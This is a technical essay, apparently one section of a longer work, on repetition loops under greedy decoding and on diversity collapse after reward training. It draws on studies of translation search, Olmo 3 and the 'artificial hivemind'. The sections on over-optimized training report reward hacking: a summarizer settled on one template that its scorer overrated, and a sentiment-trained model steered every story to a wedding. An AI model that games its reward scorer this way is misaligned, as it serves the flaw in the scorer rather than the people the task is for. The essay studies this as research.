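Greedy decoding never picks the end token, because "very" is always more probable. But the probability of 100 "very"s in a row is 0.6^100, less than one in a sextillion, and the probability approaches zero as the run gets longer. The most probable complete text is the empty one. A single "very" followed by the end token has a probability of only 0.06.

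Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that a decoding method can produce endless text from a neural network that gives such text a probability of zero. They constructed a network in which the end token always ranks last but never falls below some minimum probability. Sampling from its full distribution is certain to stop eventually, but any decoding method that leaves out the lowest-ranked token at every step will never stop. Greedy decoding always leaves that token out, and beam search and nucleus sampling can do so too.

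The proof shows only that such a network can exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. They used two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads text token by token and keeps a running summary of it. They gave each network the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and let it write up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of anything in its training text. Under greedy decoding, the simpler network did not finish within the limit in about 12 percent of cases, and the more sophisticated one in about 1.5 percent. With plain sampling, both networks finished every text. The smallest version of GPT-2, after further training on Wikipedia, did not finish 38 percent of its greedy texts within 500 tokens.

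An endless text need not be repetitive, but some of these were. One continuation listed the title "The One" dozens of times.

The simpler network left 12 percent of its texts unfinished when beam search kept one partial text at a time, 1.4 percent when it kept two, and 0.25 percent when it kept four. Part of this improvement may come from the stopping rule, since the search ended as soon as any one of its partial texts did. Still, if endless text were simply the result of maximizing probability, a search that considers more candidates should not produce so much less of it.

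Welleck and colleagues also built a version of GPT-2 in which the probability of the end token can only rise as the text gets longer. All its greedy texts ended, though a text that is guaranteed to end can still repeat itself first. The change made the model worse at predicting real writing, raising perplexity from 21 to 27.

### Searching for the most probable text

A stronger optimizer of probability would compare whole texts. Scoring every possible text individually is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible texts of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) nevertheless found a way to compare whole texts for machine translation, where the model gives probabilities to German sentences given an English one.

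Their method works because adding a token can only lower a text's probability. They began with a good translation found by beam search. The program then explored other translations one branch at a time and abandoned any branch whose probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. No translation on an abandoned branch could be more probable than that one, so the best translation found by the end of the search was the most probable overall.

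They ran this on 2,169 sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all English sentences of more than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding produced usable German largely because it often failed to find the most probable translation. Even beam search with 100 partial texts missed it for 54 percent of the sentences.

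An empty output can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose a model translates a sentence well and gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8^30, or about 0.12 percent. If the model gives even a 0.2 percent chance to stopping at once, the empty translation is more probable. Human translators almost never return an empty translation, so a perfect model would make that chance far smaller. But a slight overestimate at the first step is enough to make the empty output the more probable one, and the longer the sentence, the smaller the overestimate has to be.

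This was a fault in the models, but it did not shrink steadily as they improved. Of the four systems compared, the best rated the empty translation most probable for only 26 percent of the sentences, but the second best did so more often than the two weaker ones. Banning empty translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required the German to be at least a quarter as long as the English, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long.

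Fixing the length at a sensible value gave much better results. On the sentences for which this search was fast enough to finish, the most probable translations of the same length as beam search's scored 37.0, the same as beam search. When the length was instead set to that of the human translation, the score was 37.9. So maximizing probability over whole texts did not fill the available space with repetition, at least in translation. This result may not carry over to open-ended writing, because a model continuing a story has much more freedom than one translating an English sentence.

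The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same pattern with ordinary beam search. Translation quality peaked when the search kept ten partial texts at a time, then fell as the search widened and the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed just the right number of search errors, which they found highly unsatisfactory.

These experiments used systems from 2018 and 2019, which are far weaker than current models. Later researchers took the finding as established and looked beyond the single most probable output. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) introduced an exact search for a model's several most probable translations, on the grounds that one output is a poor sample of what a model has learned. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) introduced a version of beam search that looks for probable text that is not degenerate, a condition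 that would be unnecessary if the most probable text were reliably good. Its two examples of degeneracy are empty and repetitive outputs.

The translation results are old but still matter for the first premise. Greedy decoding is a weak optimizer of a text's probability. When Stahlberg and Byrne replaced it with a perfect optimizer, the typical failure was an empty translation. If a chatbot's loops were a small example of what strong optimization does, stronger optimization of the same quantity should have produced more loops.

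### A biased coin

The empty translations came from a fault in the models, but a perfect model could also have a strange most probable output. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and somebody tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of 0.6^100. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, in one fixed order, has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40. All heads is more probable by a factor of

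(0.6 / 0.4)^40 = 1.5^40 ≈ 11 million.

Yet nobody who tosses this coin is ever likely to see 100 heads in a row. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60. The sequences with exactly 60 heads have a combined probability of about 8 percent, and those with 50 to 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97 percent.

Statisticians call the single most probable outcome the mode. The mode is a poor guide to the coin's behavior because typical outcomes, though each much less probable, are vastly more numerous. Sampling produces these typical outcomes, whereas searching for the mode may produce something unlike any of them.

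A program that predicted the coin perfectly and used greedy decoding would write "heads" forever. It would do so without either of the main causes of real loops, which are errors in the model's probabilities and a tendency to copy itself. The first premise is right here, since always taking the most probable option is enough to cause the repetition. Greedy decoding also finds the mode, the most probable sequence, because each toss is independent of the others.

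Information theory describes the gap between modes and typical outcomes in general terms. The entropy of a source, H, measures in bits how unpredictable each step is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and the biased coin has about 0.97. *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical sequence of n steps has a probability of about 2^(−nH). For 100 tosses of the biased coin, this is about 2^(−97), which matches the probability of one particular sequence with 60 heads.

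Sima and colleagues connect this to repetition through a theorem by Mark Kac. In a source whose statistics don't change over time, the average wait before a sequence comes up again is one divided by its probability. A typical sequence of n steps therefore comes back after about 2^(nH) steps, so lower entropy H means earlier repetition.

Lowering the temperature shortens the wait. At temperature 1, a typical run of ten tosses of the biased coin recurs after about 840 tosses. At 0.5, the chance of heads rises to 69 percent and the wait falls to about 480 tosses. At 0.2, the chance of heads is 88 percent and the wait is about 37 tosses. In the limit of zero temperature, every toss is heads and the same run recurs immediately.

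Sima and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, temperature sampling produces the most unpredictable text whose average log-probability under the model stays above a chosen floor. The temperature is fixed throughout, and the floor determines its value. The proof assumes that all the model's step-by-step probabilities are known in advance and ignores how each chosen token changes the probabilities of later ones. It therefore leaves out the self-reinforcement that makes real loops hard to escape.

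Language also differs from a coin because the most probable next word usually changes with each word. A program reciting a memorized encyclopedia has an entropy of zero, since it assigns every next word a probability of 1, but it can write for a very long time without repeating itself. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes ordinary language models, including Llama 3.1, that were trained on a small set of texts until they fitted those texts almost perfectly, long past the point at which developers would normally stop. These models often put nearly all their probability on one token, but the text they produced by greedy decoding was much less repetitive than before.

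Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, can produce varied text even from a model with extremely concentrated probabilities. With a weighted coin, it keeps giving the same result because the same side is most probable at every toss. It causes a loop in language only if the model keeps returning to the same most probable option.

### Gwern Branwen's repetition trap

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, discussed loops with several other people in an online forum. One of them suggested that the models might be behaving optimally when they loop, because anyone who saw a phrase repeated three times and had to guess what came next would guess the same phrase again.

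Branwen called the repetition trap "strange and troubling". If the most probable text is repetitive, planning further ahead and choosing the most probable continuation leads to repetition rather than better writing, however much computing power a program has. And if probability doesn't distinguish good text from bad, it is unclear what the probabilities mean. Branwen also didn't think people would expect such gibberish to go on, since they would assume it had to stop at some point.

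A respondent who had written a custom sampling method for language models defended the model's predictions, arguing that a human writer would break off but wouldn't have produced such repetitive text in the first place. A model initially assigns very little probability to its text belonging to a bizarre genre in which everything repeats. As repeats accumulate, it should shift toward that genre, just as a predictor of maze walks should shift after several turns back in a row.

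The argument applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that a text belongs to the repeating genre start at one to a million. Suppose also that each sentence has a 99 percent chance of repeating the last in that genre, and a 0.1 percent chance in ordinary writing. Each repeat then multiplies those odds by 990, the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Repeats so far | Odds that the text is in the repeating genre | Chance of another repeat |
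|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 1,010 | 0.2% |
| 2 | About even | 49% |
| 3 | 970 to 1 | 99% |

Two repeats raise a one-in-a-million possibility to about even odds. After three, a reasonable predictor is nearly certain that a fourth is coming. These numbers are invented, and a more skeptical starting point would delay the change, but only by one repeat for each 990-fold reduction in the starting odds.

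The calculation is also consistent with Branwen's point that the repetition should eventually stop. If the chance of continuing is 99 percent, there is a 1 percent chance of stopping after each repeat. Sampling from these predictions would produce about 99 more repeats on average and would be certain to leave the loop eventually, but greedy decoding never would, because it always picks the most likely continuation. The model's predictions can therefore be entirely reasonable even though they give the endless loop produced by greedy decoding a probability of zero.

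The respondent recognized that this doesn't explain why a loop begins, and suggested an initial misstep, a token that happens to make the text slightly too repetitive. Another participant argued that a search for the most probable output as a whole, rather than one token after another, should then learn to avoid the misstep. The same numbers are evidence against this. Entering the repeating genre lowers the text's probability by a factor of a million, but only once, and each further repeated sentence barely lowers it. An ordinary sentence lowers it by a factor of about 10^21, if each of its 20 tokens is about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 options, which is how hard human writing was for GPT-2 to predict. A program looking for the most probable text of ten sentences would therefore choose the repeating genre despite the initial drop in probability.

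GPT-2's perplexity figures also suggest that the model's probabilities favor loops. They imply that, over 200 tokens, the model typically assigned greedy text a probability roughly 10^183 times that of human text. Higher probability didn't always mean more looping, though, since beam search produced slightly more probable text than greedy decoding but looped less than half as often.

Whether a loop is the most probable text depends on whether the length is fixed in advance. If the program may stop, and the chance that a text ends after the first sentence is one in a hundred, ending there is ten thousand times as probable as continuing into the kind of text that repeats. A search for the most probable text would then stop almost at once, much as the translation models did.

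I think Branwen was right that probability is a poor way to score whole texts, and the respondent was right that this doesn't make the individual predictions wrong. In the coin example, the probabilities are perfect, but anyone who used them to pick the best sequence of tosses would pick a ridiculous one.

### Testing the reply

Experiments can also test the respondent's account. If it is right, loops should begin with a small mistake that makes the text a little odd, and better models should make fewer such mistakes.

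Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for mistakes in what a model writes before it starts to loop. Exposure bias is the idea that a model trained only on human text can go wrong when it has to continue its own. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web pages, and 93 percent of its greedy continuations fell into a loop. For 50 of these, they compared the text before the loop with the original page's text at the same place. Without knowing which was which, they identified the model's text 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model's text tended to be less informative and to fit the opening less well.

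The generated passages also scored as less natural than real ones under a second model, which was trained to fill in missing words and so had no particular bias toward text written from left to right. The scores dropped most sharply right after the human-written opening ended. GPT-2's internal activity was also different when it processed its own text than when it processed human text.

This is consistent with an initial misstep but doesn't prove it. Chiang and Chen judged the pairs themselves, and whatever causes a loop could also cause the bland text before it. They describe their two findings as necessary conditions and conclude only that exposure bias is likely part of the cause.

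Other evidence suggests that the models' predictions are less reasonable than the respondent supposed. Guan and Huang (2023) found that models such as GPT-2 overestimate the probability that a token will repeat. They attribute this to models learning simple repetitive patterns first, because these are easier to pick up than the rest of language. To correct it, they saved a copy of a model from early in its training and penalized the finished model for resembling that copy wherever the copy had wrongly predicted a repeat. This reduced repetition on two datasets without making the text less fluent.

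Guan and Huang's result concerns repeated tokens in general. It could explain why greedy decoding so often reaches a second copy of a sentence, but it doesn't show that a model's probability for a fourth copy after three is too high. Overestimating the chance of repetition matters much more early on than later, when another repeat really is likely.

Branwen doubted that larger models would be any better, and suspected that new sampling methods were hiding the problem. The evidence so far favors the respondent on this point, since larger models within the same family have looped less even under greedy decoding.

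### Why image models seemed immune

Branwen's remaining objection was that if loops come from sensible predictions about repetition, they should also appear in models that generate other kinds of data, such as images. OpenAI's Image GPT generates a picture piece by piece, as GPT-2 generates text. Branwen had seen hundreds of its pictures, and in none of them had the model got stuck repeating itself.

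The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI sampled its published pictures at temperature 1, and text models rarely loop at that temperature either. GPT-2 did so in 0.22 percent of passages. If Image GPT looped at the same rate, there would be about an even chance of seeing no loops in 300 pictures. Repetition is also harder to recognize as a fault in a picture, since a normal picture of a clear sky or a brick wall is repetitive too.

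Branwen also mentioned diffusion models, which start from noise and refine all parts of an output together. They don't extend a text from its own earlier words, so they have no obvious way to build on a small earlier misstep. If they don't loop, that is roughly what the respondent's account predicts.

In later experiments, models that Pipis and colleagues trained on mazes, without any text, also looped. Welleck and colleagues tested networks with a different design from GPT-2, and these also failed to stop. Together, the results make it less likely that loops are peculiar to human language or to one kind of network, though neither result concerns images. Greedy decoding of an image model would be a fairer test of Branwen's objection than any number of sampled images.

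## Loss of variety across answers after reward training

A model that never falls into a repetition loop can still give almost the same answer every time somebody asks. This is called diversity collapse, and according to the argument from analogy, reward training causes it. The clearest early cases came from OpenAI, where researchers had optimized models too strongly for a score.

### Two cases of training pushed too far

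Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used reward training to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. The rewards came from a scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

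To test how far they could optimize against the scorer, the researchers also trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of it, varying the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people's ratings fell further below what the scorer predicted, until the summaries it scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

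One of these over-optimized summarizers used a single template for nearly every post. Three of the posts were about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, a landlord who had not repaired a fridge, and someone who could not find the motivation to look for work. All three summaries described a person who "stubbornly postponees" something, added three question marks and a remark about "negatively effecting" some part of life, and ended with a demand for change.

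The summaries still mentioned the fridge and the gymnastics, so they were alike in form but not in facts. People disliked them, which means the model had settled on a style that the scorer overrated, not on the best possible summary. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for using a KL penalty, and both apply here. The penalty discourages the model from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the scorer saw in training.

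The other case is only an anecdote. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the LessWrong forum, loosely retells a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI had accidentally over-trained a model to write text that a scoring model would rate as positive in sentiment. Whatever story they gave it to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot turned toward the wedding in a fairly sensible way, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

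The wedding parties resemble Yudkowsky's optimizer more closely than anything in the earlier loop experiments. The model reached the same outcome from many different beginnings, by whatever route each beginning allowed. But Christiano said the researchers tried only prompts from a collection of fiction, and as far as he knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

### An example with the wrong cause

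Most of *Mysteries of mode collapse* is about text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The author asked it whether bugs are real. Even at temperature 1, it kept replying that there is no one answer to this question. When the author rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word.

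When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 made little difference to its answers about bugs, and at 1.9 the answers became nonsense without first becoming usefully varied. The training evidently did something more complicated than lower the temperature.

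The author first attributed all this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and put that explanation in the post's title. The author later added a correction at the top of the post, after several credible sources said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 by reinforcement learning. OpenAI had said only that it used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. The author had discussed the supposed effects of reinforcement learning with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake.

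The observations are instead evidence that another kind of training can have the same effect. They also show that researchers cannot tell which stage of training removed the variety by examining only the finished model. Researchers have to compare copies of the model from before and after each stage.

### From summaries to a whole family of models

In an early comparison of this kind, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied by several measures, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Variety fell both across repeated summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. However, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following tasks.

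Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduced variety. One attributed the loss to preference training in stories, another to the reward step in creative tasks, and a third to imitation in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that the disagreement was related to the training data, whose effects earlier work had not separated from those of the method.

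They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. All 13 copies in the study have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model. The full training has three stages:

- imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers;
- preference training, which makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse one;
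- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

Preference training and reinforcement learning both count as reward training, since both raise the probability of answers that score or compare well.

Two lines of models went through all three stages. The "Think" models imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" models imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT, with the reasoning removed. Six other models skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning.

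Karouzos and colleagues gave every model prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, computer programs, math problems, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They collected 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and ignored any reasoning before the final answer. They then compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The diversity score for a prompt is one minus the average similarity of the 120 possible pairs of answers, so it is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

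The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both full lines lost about two thirds of their variety. By another measure, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to 3.4 distinct answers, while the finished models' were equivalent to about 1.8. The sampling settings explain little of this loss, because lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its diversity by only 11 percent.

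In the Think models, all the loss of variety occurred at the imitation stage. The two reward stages then roughly canceled out, with reinforcement learning slightly increasing variety. In the Instruct models, variety fell by 28 points over the reward stages, a substantial loss but less than the 38 points lost at the imitation stage.

Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model rather than the base model. At that point, the Think model had already imitated its two teachers and had only 38 percent of the original diversity left. Training on the broader examples raised this to 62 percent, so this round of imitation by itself made the model considerably more varied.

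This is the study's best evidence that the examples matter more than the method. However, the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of sources, and retraining a collapsed model may not have the same effect as training a fresh one.

### What reinforcement learning alone did

The 93 percent in the last row is only weak evidence that reward training preserves variety, because these models also learned much less. They answered 50 to 61 percent of a set of school math problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished Think model. A GPT model rated their stories about as good as the base model's, which is unsurprising, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories. Some of their variety probably survived because the training had changed them so little.

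One of the six did learn something difficult. After longer training on code, it solved about 67 percent of a set of programming problems on the first try, up from 2 percent for the base model. The variety among its correct programs, measured by differences in program structure, was 0.58, almost the same as the base model's 0.59. The embedding measure fell from 0.12 to 0.07. So a large gain from reward need not bring a large loss of variety, although the size of the loss depends on the measure.

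The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88 percent. Reinforcement learning could also reduce diversity sharply when a problem had one right answer. On the school math problems, that stage alone lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 37 points.

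Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer directly, to check whether reasoning first was making their answers so similar. On most tasks the answers stayed as similar as before and became less accurate, so the researchers concluded that the narrowing is built into the trained network. Their results for summaries don't fit this conclusion very well, because without reasoning the finished model's summaries were about twice as varied, though also much worse.

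### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety is only variety among wrong answers. There are many ways to get a math problem wrong, so a model that stops making mistakes will give more similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks whose answers a program can check, first over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. Any reduction among the correct answers can't come from removing errors.

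| Task | Share of the lost diversity that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 83% |
| Math problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among broken programs, while most of the loss on the format task was a real narrowing of the answers. Whether diversity collapse is a problem or just quality control can therefore depend on the task.

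Less variety weakens an often-used way to improve a model's accuracy, which is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This helps only if the attempts differ. On algebra problems, one of the models with only reinforcement learning and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49 percent of the time, but the first had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

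Stories and questions about values have no correct answers, so removing mistakes can't explain a loss of diversity in the responses to them. On one collection of questions about contested topics, the Think models lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity.

### New words for the same story

When the models wrote stories, two measures of variety moved in opposite directions. One counts distinct sequences of one to five words across the 16 stories and corrects for their length. The other is the embedding score, which is meant to capture meaning.

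| Measure, for stories | Base model | Finished Think model |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Equivalent number of distinct stories out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 |

Counting words would show that training more than tripled the variety, even though a reader would find fewer different stories.

Repetition loops may explain part of the first row. A loop adds almost no new word sequences, and base models are prone to loops at low temperatures, so the base model may have scored low because individual stories repeated themselves. If so, training reduced repetition within stories but increased it across them. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this.

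A third measure, of whether sentences in one story contradict the corresponding sentences in another, fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, so the trained model's stories still differed in what happened. They had become more alike in theme and style, and the judge preferred them to the base model's stories 97 percent of the time.

### The same answer from different companies

Similar answers from one model would matter less if people could get different ones by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give different answers, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

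Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from an average of about eight models.

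The similarity figures seem more alarming than they should. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, and they warn that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. Two people who each write a one-sentence metaphor about time will also produce similar sentences, because both will be short, in English and about time.

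Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some real sameness remains after this correction, but much of the headline figure arises because the answers respond to the same request.

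Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 81 percent compared time to a river. The share was 90 percent among the older answers, which came from 43 other models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that usually produces this metaphor might be reproducing human habits quite accurately.

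Nobody knows how often people would say it, because neither study has human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set from paid online workers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may be alike because companies use overlapping data or train on text written by one another's models, but they leave the cause to future research. They compared finished models rather than stages of training, so their results can't show that reward training made the models alike.

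### Raters who prefer the familiar

Reward training might narrow a model's answers even when the scorer matches people's preferences perfectly. Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the finding, raters tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A scorer that learned people's preferences without error would then learn this one too.

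A small calculation shows what such a preference could do. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of reward training multiplies each answer's original probability p by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters give each a bonus of α log p for familiarity. The multiplier for the bonus is p^(α/β), so the new probability is proportional to

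p × p^(α/β) = p^(1 + α/β).

Lowering the temperature has the same effect. If α equals β, training changes the probabilities in the way a temperature of 0.5 did in the toy model of soup. It makes "hot" more probable, even though no rater thinks it is a better word than "cold". The effect grows as the KL penalty gets weaker, because β is then smaller.

Here the sameness comes from what people reward, whereas in the over-optimized summarizer it came from a scorer that predicted people's preferences incorrectly. The calculation can't fully explain the loss of variety, though. If reward training only ever lowered the temperature, raising it again would restore the variety, but that failed with text-davinci-002.

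Errors in reward models, the learned scorers used in training, can further reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward models' scores. Agreement dropped considerably among answers that people considered about equally good. When a reward model scores such answers differently, training favors some of them over others that would have served just as well.

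### Models that vary too much

Calling a model too uniform requires a standard for how varied its answers should be. Skobelev and colleagues used human answers as that standard and found that models can be either more or less varied.

They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. In the toy model of soup, this chance is

0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345,

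which is the same as for a choice among 1/0.345, or 2.9, equally likely words. They then divide the model's chance by the chance for people. A ratio of 2 means the model in effect chooses among half as many options as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models, two from Google and two from Alibaba, that had been trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of a particular kind of person, such as an older woman from a certain region. Three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was fairly close to the human level. In another experiment, the models wrote programs, and the researchers compared their structure with that of programs people had written for the same problems. Google's models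 were too uniform, with a ratio as high as 1.64, while Alibaba's were too varied, with a ratio as low as 0.74.

Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the human answers. After about 3,000 examples from a survey, every model had a typical ratio within 10 percent of 1 on that survey. Training on human programs also moved all four models toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. But a small number of examples could make a model match humans less well. The model that had been closest to the human level became much too uniform early in training, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered.

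Learning from only a few examples can narrow a model even if the examples are perfectly representative. For instance, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. A model that has seen only a few tosses might put the chance of heads at 0.6 or, just as easily, at 0.4. These errors average out to zero, but in both cases two tosses sampled from the model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Random errors in learning therefore make a model more repetitive on average. Systematic errors can make it more or less repetitive, and a model that starts out too close to an even spread will be too varied until training corrects it.

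Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of human answers. The two matching chances never differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, which measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect predictor would. As the model gets better at predicting what people say, its variety has to approach theirs, so imitation does not inherently lead to sameness.

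### Reward or narrow examples

The Olmo 3 comparison varied several things at once. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) compared training methods in a more controlled experiment. Each question described an everyday situation and two reasonable responses that reflected opposing values, for example one that put the individual first and one that put the group first. The training always favored the same side.

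Models trained by imitation chose the favored side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Preference training and reinforcement learning also made the models choose it more and more often. The models gradually lost the ability to take the other side, even when the prompt told them to. With the two reward methods, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made this loss worse.

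Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which response belonged to the other side. Training the model further on that skill alone restored much of the lost ability, but its default answers stayed mostly one-sided. A model that always gives one answer may therefore have lost the alternatives or may not be using them.

So a narrow target produces narrow answers whether a model imitates it or is rewarded for hitting it. In the Olmo 3 models, reward training caused none of the net loss in the Think line, 28 of the 66 points lost in the Instruct line, and a 7-point loss where it was the only training after the base model. The rest came from imitation, mostly of just two teachers. The second premise of the argument from analogy is therefore true of some reward training, especially the summarizer's, but reward was not the main cause of sameness in the models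 researchers have traced most closely.

These numbers don't fairly measure how much each training stage contributed to the loss of variety. The Think and Instruct lines lost variety at different stages but finished at nearly the same level. Preference training removed little from the Think models, perhaps because little variety remained after imitation. If the later stages would have brought any model down to about that level, the figures show which stage removed the variety first more than which stage was necessary.

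DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which wrote some of the examples, had themselves been through reward training. A student model that copies a teacher's uniform answers loses variety through imitation, even if reward training made those answers uniform. Separating the effects of imitation and reward training would require a model that had imitated only a large and varied collection of human answers, with its variety measured before and after its first reward training. Karouzos and colleagues had no such model to test.

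## When maximizing leads to sameness

Reward training made some models far more uniform and barely changed others, so we can't tell from the measurements alone whether maximizing leads to sameness. The third premise of the argument from analogy is that maximizers tend to settle on one best option and repeat it. One way to test this premise is to set aside the details of training and work out which behavior would score highest. The result depends heavily on exactly what the system maximizes.

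### Why a single answer is always good enough

Suppose a model gives answer y to some request with probability π(y), and that answer earns a reward R(y). The model's average reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible answers. Because each R(y) is fixed, the average reward is linear in the probabilities.

The average reward is linear in the probabilities, so returns never diminish. In the toy model of soup, "good" scored 0.9 and "hot" scored 0.6. Each percentage point of probability moved from "hot" to "good" raises the average reward by the same 0.003. If moving some of the probability is worthwhile, moving all of it is better, so the toy model did best by always producing "good". Whatever the rewards, giving a single answer every time is among the best strategies.

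Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, used this argument to explain a failure in creative writing. They rewarded a model for confidence by scoring each token with the logarithm of the probability that an earlier copy of the model gave it. The average reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so in any given context it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the copy's most probable token. Taken to its limit, this training turns a model that samples into one that decodes greedily. In practice it made the writing more formulaic, though a judge model's score on a test of long-form writing still rose slightly, from 83.1 to 84.5. A bonus for tokens typical of good writing in particular, rather than of text in general, raised the score to 86.3.

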